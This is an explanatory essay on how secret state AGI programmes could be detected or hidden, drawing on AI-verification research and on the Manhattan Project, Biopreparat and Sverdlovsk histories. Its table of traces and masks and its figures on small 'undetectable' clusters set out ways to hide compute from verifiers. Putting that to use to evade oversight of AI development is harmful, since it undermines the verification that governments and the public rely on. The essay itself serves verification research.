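# Secret national AGI programmes: what would reveal them and how they could be hidden

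## What a secret AGI programme would need, and what could give it away

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Private companies, mostly American and Chinese, lead the work towards it. A secret AGI programme would be a state-directed effort whose existence, purpose or scale the government hides. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a programme in any country.

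The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, examines how Washington could set up and secure such a project, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers how it could be made safe. These proposals are not evidence that a programme is already under way. Mitre (2025) pointed to a clear motive for one in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, when he warned that AGI might give whoever has it first a decisive weapon, for instance in cyberwar. He also said that government was not the one developing the technology.

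Most of the thinking about how to detect a secret programme comes from people who study treaties and ask how members of a hypothetical agreement to limit AI would detect violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts a secret state project with hidden data centres first among the three kinds of violator it considers. The numbers in this work still apply today, but no such treaty is in force, so a government that hid an AGI programme would not be breaking one, and no inspector has a right to visit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the size of the problem among the open research questions.

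The cases ahead are therefore partly analogies. They include weapons programmes that historians have documented, chip smuggling that investigators have partly traced, and calculations of what a state could hide. None is a secret AGI programme, and lessons from uranium or anthrax may not apply to computer chips.

### Four things to hide

A government can keep secret that a programme exists, what it is for, how large it is, or how far it has got, and it can hide one of these without hiding the rest. A ministry could announce a supercomputer for weather forecasting and train a general-purpose model on it, so that outsiders would know about the building but not its real purpose. A state could admit to an AGI effort but understate its size by a factor of ten. It could also be open about the effort and its size but not its results. Outsiders have the least evidence about results, because a trained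 model is a set of files and a better one doesn't take up more land.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centres and the undeclared use of known data centres as separate problems. Different tools are useful for each. Satellite pictures can help find hidden buildings, but they do little to reveal undeclared use, since a data centre looks the same from above whichever model its chips are training.

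Analysts call a legitimate activity "cover" when it explains away the traces of a secret one. A secret AI programme would have unusually good cover, because commercial AI companies buy the same chips, build the same kinds of data centres and hire the same kinds of engineers.

### The size of the thing

Compute means the computing power used to train and run AI models, and also the chips that supply it. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

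Chips differ considerably in speed, so analysts convert them to a common reference, the Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, calculates H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. These figures are based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

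A cluster of 100,000 H100s makes a useful yardstick. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, worked out its appetite for electricity from the parts:

- Each chip draws 700 watts, and the rest of its server adds about 575 watts per chip. That makes 1,275 watts, or 127.5 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 chips.
- Storage, network switches and other equipment add roughly 10%, which brings the total to about 140 MW. Patel and Nishball round this up to 150 MW.

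In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) arrive at about 130 MW from Nvidia's data sheet for the servers. So the usual range of 130 to 150 MW mostly reflects what each writer counted. Cooling can push the figure higher. Patel and Nishball give a yearly consumption of 1.59 terawatt-hours, which averages about 180 MW, presumably because it includes the whole facility. For comparison, they put El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at an American national laboratory, at 30 MW.

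What would the cluster buy? At 35% of peak speed, which Patel and Nishball give as the upper end of what laboratories achieve with 8-bit arithmetic, the sum for a 100-day run is

100,000 chips × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is about 28 times their estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It is also slightly more than the largest training run on Epoch AI's public record, xAI's Grok 4, at around 5 × 10²⁶. The servers alone would cost over $4 billion.

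Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a programme that wants to stay at the frontier has to become more conspicuous every year. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of ability, by roughly a factor of three a year according to the estimate Scher and Thiergart use. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. A state willing to reach a given ability later could therefore do so with less compute. Which trend matters more depends on how much compute AGI requires, which nobody knows.

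Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) counts roughly 20 million chips shipped worldwide by late 2025, so the 100,000-chip cluster would be about 0.5% of the total. Epoch AI's import data, summarised in *AI chips*, place 72% of the compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

Dark compute means AI chips whose location or use is unknown to those trying to account for them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from Epoch AI's tally of 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. They expect that further work would trace much of the remaining 4.5 million and leave on the order of a million, which they use as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. This ceiling applies only to chips without a known owner. A government that borrowed capacity from a well-known company would be using chips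 already counted among the 15.7 million.

### Inputs, traces and masks

Every input to a programme leaves a signature, or observable trace, such as heat, a purchase or a move of staff. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) paired five ways of looking for these traces with the way they expected each to be evaded. The table below arranges their pairs by input and fills the gaps from Scher and from Koopmanschap and Barten. The entries for data are the most speculative, because Koopmanschap and Barten collected methods for finding hidden facilities from eight proposals, and none of those methods involves looking for data.

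| Input | Trace it leaves | Usual mask |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, customs data, the books of a handful of manufacturers | Front companies; domestic or older chips |
| Electricity | A large load that hardly varies between day and night | A bigger consumer's meter; private generation; a site at a power plant |
| Cooling | Waste heat; cooling towers or chillers | Underground sites; heat released into a large body of water |
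| Buildings | Construction work, permits, new power lines | Existing industrial buildings; military bases |
| Skilled people | Job changes, silence in the journals, leaks | Small teams; strict secrecy rules |
| Money | Billions in payments for hardware | Shell companies; other evasion of financial reporting |
| Algorithms | Papers, code, records of experiments | Non-publication; small experiments |
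| Data | Bulk collection, licences, contracts for labelling | The ordinary data work of a commercial firm |

Of everything a secret programme needs, chips come from the fewest suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of the leading chips, three firms make most of the fast memory they need, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most complex chipmaking machines. Scher and Thiergart conclude from this that a verifier should follow chips from the factory rather than hunt for data centres. A state that makes its own chips avoids the foreign paperwork but must then hide a chip plant. Koopmanschap and Barten judge a secret plant for frontier chips infeasible at present.

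That swap is typical, because hiding a trace tends to move it somewhere else. An operator who generates his own power disappears from the utility's bills, but according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), the evidence then appears in the power plant's energy balance. Spreading the chips among many larger electricity users makes each load unremarkable, but more people learn the secret with each added host. Buildings may be the exception. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) rates ordinary industrial premises as an easier option than the sea floor, because equipment arrives in normal shipments, staff come and go without attracting notice, and there is little construction to see.

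A site's size affects its physical traces more than any disguise does. Koopmanschap and Barten, who round power use to 1 kilowatt per chip, describe how the cooling equipment shrinks with the number of chips. A site with 10,000 H100e draws 10 MW and needs a large water-cooled system, typically with tall cooling towers on the ground. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with nothing on the outside to distinguish it.

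The number of people a secret programme needs is harder to reduce, at least for now. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence service to track many of them by name. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that agencies would watch a rival's AI researchers for sudden changes in behaviour and investigate companies that might be fronts. However, Scher expects AI systems to take over a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it. There could then be fewer job changes to notice and fewer people who might talk to reporters.

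Developing algorithms leaves little physical evidence. Scher considers data centres and chips the only inputs to AI with a notable physical footprint. He cites an analysis by Peter Barnett of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took fewer than 8 H100 equivalents (H100e) to develop. Scher regards a cluster of that size as effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious programme eventually has to test at scale, and the electricity those tests use could again give it away.

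### Who can look, and with what

*What is Intelligence?*, a page by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists six basic ways of collecting intelligence, or five if geospatial work is counted as part of imagery.

- Human intelligence comes from people, whether recruited spies, defectors, whistleblowers or someone who talks too freely.
- Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions.
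- Imagery intelligence comes from pictures, mostly taken by satellites and aircraft.
- Measurement and signature intelligence comes from instruments that record physical effects such as heat or vibration, and agencies already use it to find underground construction.
- Open-source intelligence comes from public material: scientific papers, building permits, tenders, trade records, company reports and commercial satellite images.

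Journalists and independent researchers can use all of the open sources. They can buy satellite pictures that show objects less than a metre across and persuade insiders to talk, sometimes more easily than a foreign spy could. The law bars them from intercepting communications, and they lack the money and access for most physical measurements. They can get electricity records only if the utility cooperates, whereas a state could also use espionage.

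National technical means are the remote methods a state uses to monitor another state without its consent. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where treaties from SALT I to New START permitted such methods and forbade the parties to interfere with them. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to whistleblowers, customs data and financial records.

A site's absence from a public list is almost no evidence that someone is hiding it, because the lists cover only a small share of the world's AI computing. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, assembled from permits, company documents and satellite images, accounts for 15% of the world's AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems, estimates that it covers 10 to 20% of capacity. Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites, and most of what is missing from such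 lists is presumably ordinary business that no one has catalogued.

Governments can see more, though specialists disagree about how much more. The commentary to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), warns that states may struggle to detect secret work, for example in military facilities, even with national technical means. Baker and colleagues have more faith in human sources. They think whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence could each verify compliance if fully built, and treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. But they say the effectiveness of whistleblowing is unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, also argues that human sources will matter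 more, because AI will make technical collection cheap and fill the world with noise and disinformation.

### When a trace is evidence

An indicator is a signature that analysts watch for because it is more likely if a programme exists than if it does not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a warning method from intelligence work. The method distinguishes an indicator, which is the thing to watch for, from an indication, which is documented evidence that it has happened. An indication is still far from proof of a secret programme. An indicator is useful only to the extent that it rules out innocent explanations, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how strongly it supports the existence of a programme.

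Koopmanschap and Barten list many kinds of site, other than a secret AGI data centre, that could draw a steady 10 MW day and night. A 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, put the number of ordinary data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, big hospitals and university campuses are also on the list. A steady load is therefore almost no evidence of an AGI programme by itself. Even 150 MW, about what 100,000 H100s draw, could have an ordinary explanation, since the largest mines draw several times as much.

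A second trace helps if the innocent explanation for the first would not also produce it. A facility for 10,000 H100e fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of cooling towers on a small building is therefore unusual, which rules out most hospitals and offices but not a bank's data centre. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, and satellite images don't show who controls a facility. Finding a fence, guards and a new substation as well would add little evidence, because a commercial operator also wants them.

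Agencies have reason to watch for industrial sites being converted into data centres, but a conversion is weak evidence of a secret programme because it can also have an ordinary commercial motive. In 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, openly converted an old factory in Memphis because it could not find enough data-centre space with power elsewhere.

Analysts can miss a secret programme that exists (a false negative) or report one that does not (a false positive). Koopmanschap and Barten describe a small example of a false negative: a computer classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to pick out data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four below it. Lowering the threshold for raising an alarm reduces false negatives but adds false positives. A false negative leaves a government unprepared, while a false positive can push it into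 a race with a rival programme that does not exist. Mitre counts the instability of such a race among the dangers of AGI.

The same test applies to the lack of a confirmed programme. The public would see no confirmed programme whether no state had started one or a state had hidden one well. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how often those watching for secret programmes miss them, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that open research cannot establish what intelligence agencies can find.

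## The Manhattan Project: what outsiders noticed about the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project was the American effort, with British help, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. People who imagine a secret AGI programme usually have it in mind, and American proposals for such a programme borrow its name. The US government has declassified all 36 volumes of the project's official history, so historians can compare what outsiders noticed with what the project was actually doing.

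In fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons. These can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. A bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is hard to separate from the common one, or plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. The Manhattan Project separated uranium-235 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made plutonium at Hanford, Washington, and designed the bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

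### Half a million people

The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report that the historian Wellerstein (2013) used in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* About a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford quit or lost their jobs every month, so the total number of people who worked on the bomb was much higher. Wellerstein estimates that it had reached some 485,000 by August 1945, or one American in 250.

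Managers coped with this by telling most workers almost nothing. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what he would be doing and learned only that it was secret, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*. Even so, security officers handled more than 1,500 leaks, most of them apparently careless talk. The official history, as summarised in FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, credits the secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the troops rather than to fear of punishment.

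The Manhattan Project could not hide its towns from their neighbours. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, let the Knoxville newspapers print social notes about Oak Ridge because a complete ban would have attracted local attention. He explains this in a memoir passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*. But he tried to keep Los Alamos out of the news entirely. Its residents shared one postal address, P.O. Box 1663 in Santa Fe, which kept the town's name off their envelopes.

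The Office of Censorship, which ran a voluntary censorship system for the press, learned of the bomb only in March 1943. That June it asked some 13,000 newspapers and every radio station to avoid mentioning atomic energy, uranium, heavy water, cyclotrons and other listed subjects. By September 1944 the project's staff had counted 77 violations, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017). The request itself was a risk because any editor who read it could see which branch of physics the government cared about.

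John Raper, a columnist for the Cleveland Press, came across Los Alamos while on holiday and described it in March 1944 under the headline "Forbidden City". *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article and the army's alarmed letters about it. Raper reported a fenced and guarded town of 5,000 to 6,000 people, named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head, and mentioned rumours of huge explosions. He also passed on local guesses about its purpose: poison gas, new explosives, or a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft. Groves blocked any further stories and considered having Raper drafted to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. The Axis powers don't seem to have acted on the article.

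The military commander of Los Alamos wrote in March 1944 that many of his people went into town to shop and for weekends. Yet Raper also claimed that hardly anyone could leave, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* still describes the staff as cut off from all communication with the outside world. Though the project's purpose stayed secret, a local headmaster had told the commander that everyone in Santa Fe knew about some scientific project on the hill, and that they lost interest after a few months without news.

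### Silence in the physics journals

The trace that revealed most about the project's purpose came from physicists who tried to keep the research secret before the government took an interest. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried in early 1939 to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on chain reactions. The scheme nearly worked, but it collapsed when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which doubted that everyone would comply, chose to publish. The group's April 1939 paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments about uranium.

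Szilard had more success in 1940. He held back a paper on reactors, and colleagues persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium without seeing its significance. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee that screened fission papers before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, with no government involvement.

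The silence may have set Germany's reactor work back a good deal. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons for a reactor, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. They could have corrected the mistake if they had seen Fermi's figure.

But the silence was itself a clue, and it was noticed by Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that recent American, British and German journals contained nothing on fission, and urged him to look into a uranium bomb. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) reports that a Moscow newspaper first printed the full letter in 1988. In the letter, Flerov complains that a senior official had ignored his earlier letters. Other accounts say that what alerted Flerov was finding that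 nobody had cited his own discovery. That would have been much weaker evidence, since many good papers go uncited.

Flerov's inference was sound, because fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics in 1939 and publication in such a field does not stop by accident. But he could not tell from the silence how large the hidden work was. By Pais's account, Flerov saw the same gap in the German journals, and Germany had only a modest reactor project. Weart notes that scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on anything remotely military once war broke out, whether or not the work was part of a large programme.

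German physicists could have noticed the same gap in the American journals. Otto Hahn, who had co-discovered fission, remarked on it only in August 1945, when the British were holding him and nine colleagues at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recording them. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, finds no sign that any of them had inferred from the gap in time that the Americans were working on a bomb. They believed their own uranium work was ahead of everyone else's, so they had little reason to look.

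### People, power, a short story and spoiled film

Scientists leaving their universities left a second gap. At Farm Hall, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker recalled a 1940 letter from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes at General Electric. He told his colleague Paul Harteck that the man wasn't very good, but that the fact he was employed at all showed the Americans were working on it. Again the insight came five years late. The novelist Albert Leffingwell did better in 1944. A character in his American thriller *The Last Secret* claims that 1,600 or 1,700 physicists were working on atomic energy in government-backed laboratories. Nobody knows how Leffingwell arrived at this, though an attentive reader of the New York Times in 1940 could have worked out part of it. A censor asked the publisher to be more careful and later dismissed the book as "a load of poppycock".

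Groves understood that a claim of no activity would look suspicious. His biographer Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, says that in 1944 security officers wanted captured German agents to radio home that the United States was doing nothing in atomic energy. Groves overruled them and had the agents report a small academic effort by named scientists who had no connection with the project. Wellerstein points out that a well-informed reader in Berlin should still have asked why Fermi was missing from the list.

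According to records Reed checked for *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in August 1945, its busiest month, an average of 269 MW. That was about 0.9% of the roughly 22,700 million kilowatt-hours the United States generated in a typical month. Kenneth Nichols, a senior officer on the project, claimed that the site used one-seventh of the country's power. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the regional supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority, since Oak Ridge's full capacity of 310 MW was about 12% of the Authority's. That made Oak Ridge a conspicuous customer in Tennessee, but Reed mentions no outsider who drew any conclusion from its electricity use.

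The uranium plant also needed miles of conductor for its magnets, but defence projects needed far more copper than the country could supply, as Groves recalls in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025). His engineers instead wound the magnets with silver borrowed from the US Treasury, which incidentally kept a very large order out of the copper market.

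The best-known leak was "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill in the March 1944 issue of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. In it, an agent of the "Seilla" is sent to destroy an atomic bomb belonging to the "Sixa" ("Allies" and "Axis" spelled backwards). The story discusses the separation of uranium-235 and the design of the bomb at length. On 8 March a counter-intelligence agent visited the office of the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, who explained that all the technical material was public knowledge. Other agents had Cartmill's postman question him and recorded the return addresses on his mail. Cartmill first insisted that the science was his own, then handed over letters showing that Campbell had supplied it.

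The investigators found no leak. A security officer at Oak Ridge nevertheless concluded that collecting the public facts in one convenient place was dangerous, and Campbell received a stern letter. The files leave little doubt about this, but the story was less prophetic than its reputation suggests. In August 1943 Campbell had assured Cartmill that researchers already had pounds of separated uranium-235. Reed's electricity records for the main separation plant start only that November, so Campbell was guessing, and he was wrong. A German reader who believed him would have overestimated American progress.

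Fallout from the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, on 16 July 1945, spoiled some of Kodak's film. It got into river water that an Indiana mill, well over 1,500 kilometres away, used to make cardboard, and film packed in the cardboard developed fogged spots. The mill made one contaminated batch on 6 August, the day of the Hiroshima bombing, and the film took about two weeks to fog. The bomb was public knowledge by then, although popular versions of the story have Kodak discovering the secret before the public did. J. H. Webb, the Kodak scientist who traced the cause, held back his findings until 1949, according to ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)*. The episode is good evidence that a nuclear test is hard to hide, but it doesn't show that anyone detected the programme before the test.

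### What the spies supplied

While Flerov was reading journals, the Soviet Union also had agents with access to the work itself. Shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, these agents reported that Britain and the United States were making a massive effort to build a fission weapon, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. This contradicted what Soviet experts had been saying. In April 1941, the Radium Institute in Leningrad had called the practical use of fission energy "a more or less distant prospect", in an assessment that the Wilson Center has published as *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*.

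The reports came months before Flerov's letter and were far more specific. Documents that Russia's foreign intelligence service released in 1992 contained extraordinary detail about the project, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998). The most famous source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos and later confessed.

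Igor Golovin, who took part in the Soviet bomb effort, gave two different answers about whether the letter mattered. According to JF Ptak Science Books, a second-hand source, he told the American physicist Herbert York that the lack of any American response to the spontaneous-fission paper was "one of the foundations" of the Soviet belief in an American bomb. In a 1989 interview he said only that the letter may have played some role. He also described a meeting in November 1942 at which Stalin asked four senior scientists how seriously he should take "the information he had". That sounds much more like intelligence reports than a lieutenant's remarks about journals. The scientists confirmed that the work was important, and Stalin ordered a small programme to begin.

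The spies probably mattered more to the decision, and certainly to the design that followed. Flerov provided a second line of evidence that did not depend on trusting a spy, and he was qualified to interpret it.

The project's security staff did not know how badly they were doing against Soviet agents. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, reports that an internal history written in 1944 credited prompt action with stopping any substantial amount of information from getting out. A government running a secret programme can therefore be wrong about who has noticed it.

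### The bomb Germany was not building

The Allies made the opposite mistake about Germany. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that German atomic bombs might start falling in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no access to intelligence on the subject and, as Wellerstein (2015) shows in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans and had acted on it. The Germans did know about as much, but at almost the same time they decided that a bomb would take too long and cost too much, and they left their programme at the research stage.

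Compton's fear was reasonable in 1942, and it also suited him, because he wanted the American work to go faster. Fear of Germany peaked just as the United States moved from studying the bomb to building it. This false positive helped drive the United States to race against Germany after Germany had already dropped out.

Evidence against a German bomb accumulated slowly. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account that calls for some caution, reports that by mid-1942 the British knew that Norwegian heavy water was going to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, which suggested experiments rather than production. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German effort was making no real progress. It had a source inside a German scientific publishing house, saw no sign of industrial plants, and could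 follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, much more easily than would be expected if he were running a crash programme.

Groves would not accept this. In January 1944 he replied that the evidence was "indirect and negative" and that reports of German uranium stocks still needed explaining. He was right that not seeing a programme doesn't prove there isn't one. But by then he knew as well as anyone how much a bomb required. A German equivalent of Oak Ridge would have been hard to miss, so the failure to find one was strong evidence that none existed, and he gave it too little weight. His reasons were that even a small chance of a German bomb was intolerable to him and that, as Wellerstein observes, the uncertainty could justify nearly anything the project's leaders wanted to do.

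Physical access finally settled the question of a German bomb. The Alsos mission, a team of Allied soldiers and scientists, followed the advancing armies into Europe, where it seized documents, inspected laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German scientists and materials.

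In February 1945 the FBI reported that Germany had also tried to learn about the bomb project. German intelligence had radioed questions to an agent whom the FBI secretly controlled, asking where the Americans made heavy water and how they shielded their laboratories. The Germans did not ask about uranium separation, and they took no account of the huge carbon-based reactors at Hanford. Wellerstein considers the questions the best available sign of how little Germany knew.

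### How far the comparison with AGI goes

Of the signs that could reveal an atomic bomb project, the activities of skilled people are the most applicable to AGI. British intelligence treated Heisenberg's fairly normal life as evidence about the German bomb effort, and some observers now argue similarly that no secret AGI project can exist because the leading researchers are still working in public view. This argument is weaker than it looks. Fermi had to leave Columbia to build a reactor, whereas today's researchers already work inside companies that guard their results, so a government could enlist them without moving them. It may have little choice, because researchers might refuse to relocate. Dean Ball, a policy researcher interviewed by AI Frontiers, expects that top engineers ordered to move to rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

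Electricity use could also help reveal an AGI programme, but the United States generates much more electricity than it did in 1945. American power stations now generate roughly 500 gigawatts on average, so the 150 MW cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier would use about 0.03% of the total. To use the same share as Oak Ridge did in 1945, a programme would need about 4.5 gigawatts, enough for about three million H100s. A cluster large enough to matter could still stand out locally, as Oak Ridge did in Tennessee, unless it was surrounded by other data centres.

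Missing papers were a good indicator of secret government work in 1942 because physicists normally published everything. AI companies already withhold much of their best work for commercial reasons, so papers can be missing without any government involvement. The later history of secret cryptography and of Chinese AI research is a better guide to how much such gaps reveal.

AI has no equivalent of uranium or plutonium. In the early 1940s hardly anyone outside a weapons or reactor project wanted heavy water by the tonne, which is why two delivery addresses were so informative. Reactors can leave radioactivity in rivers, and a bomb test scatters it across a continent. AI chips sell by the million to ordinary companies, and a finished model can be tested indoors unnoticed. The wartime project also relied on a cooperative press and a patriotic workforce, which a peacetime government could not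 count on.

Theft would also give a rival much more than it did in the 1940s. Fuchs helped the Soviet Union with the bomb's design, but it still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and it did not test a bomb until August 1949. Pais retells Golovin's story that earlier that year Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, showed Stalin a nickel-plated ball ten centimetres across that contained all the plutonium the country had made. A trained AI model takes up perhaps a few terabytes, so a spy with unrestricted access could copy it, and a rival with enough chips could then run it straight away.

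## Biopreparat and Iraq: a weapons programme missed and one imagined

The Manhattan Project stayed secret for about three years, in wartime. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme in peacetime for most of two decades, although it had joined the treaty banning such weapons. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its directors defected. In 2002 American and British intelligence made the opposite mistake and reported that Iraq was running weapons programmes that had ended years earlier.

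Biological weapons are bacteria, viruses or toxins prepared for use against people, animals or crops. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, but allows research on vaccines and other defences.

### A front made of real laboratories

In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership created an organisation, later called Biopreparat, whose official business was drugs, vaccines and modern biotechnology. Davis (1999) reports in *Nuclear blindness* that civilian work never took up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites. Davis, who followed the programme for British defence intelligence, thinks it employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 at separate Defence Ministry laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists also cites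 a lower estimate of just over 40,000, about 9,000 of them scientists. Some of the sites were garages and workshops, so the total depends heavily on who counts as working on weapons.

Most of these people did not officially know the purpose of their work. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013) describe two cover stories. Local people were told that an institute did civilian research, and staff with more access were told that it worked on defence against germ weapons. Only those with a special clearance were officially told that the work was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute near Novosibirsk, that was 30 people out of 4,200. An outsider who saw through the civilian story would therefore have found a second, legal explanation behind it. Many insiders must still have guessed the truth, which Igor Domaradsky, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought was obvious.

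Soviet officials told weapons scientists that the United States was doing the same, although it had renounced biological weapons in 1969. But until mid-1971, according to the Maryland slides, an American deception operation fed Moscow false hints that a secret programme was continuing. The lecturer calls this "inconceivably stupid", though it may have made no difference, since none of the available Politburo papers mentions it.

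### Anthrax downwind of Compound 19

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. Soviet doctors who presented this account in the United States in 1988 said that 79 people had caught the disease by eating and 17 through the skin, and that 64 had died. The story was believable because anthrax had occurred naturally among the region's livestock since before 1917.

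American analysts learned of the Sverdlovsk outbreak about six months late, from Soviet émigrés and a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. According to the National Security Archive, which has published the declassified reports, they then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks, decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defence minister. They had held this evidence for months but had not known to look closely at Sverdlovsk.

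By 1980 the CIA had concluded that anthrax had been released from a weapons facility. It was right, but parts of its case were wrong. Some of the reports it used described an explosion and a thousand deaths. Deaths had also continued for nearly two months. Because analysts believed that inhaled anthrax acted within days, they supposed that the later victims had eaten contaminated meat.

The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, but he distrusted the second-hand accounts behind it. In 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible". He had some reason to doubt the agencies, because they were also accusing the Soviet Union's allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, and the evidence did not support that charge.

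Meselson got permission to visit Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, pieced the outbreak together from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with relatives and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. These sources gave them 77 patients, 11 of whom had survived. They then narrowed down the place and time of infection:

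- They marked where each patient had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Of the 66 whose home and workplace they knew, 60 fell in a narrow strip about 4 km long, which ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.
- Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reserve training at an army base inside the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April.
- Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that Monday and hardly ever again that month.
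- Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 km away.

Cases caused by contaminated meat would not have followed the wind's path. The longest incubation period was 43 days, so the late deaths needed no separate explanation.

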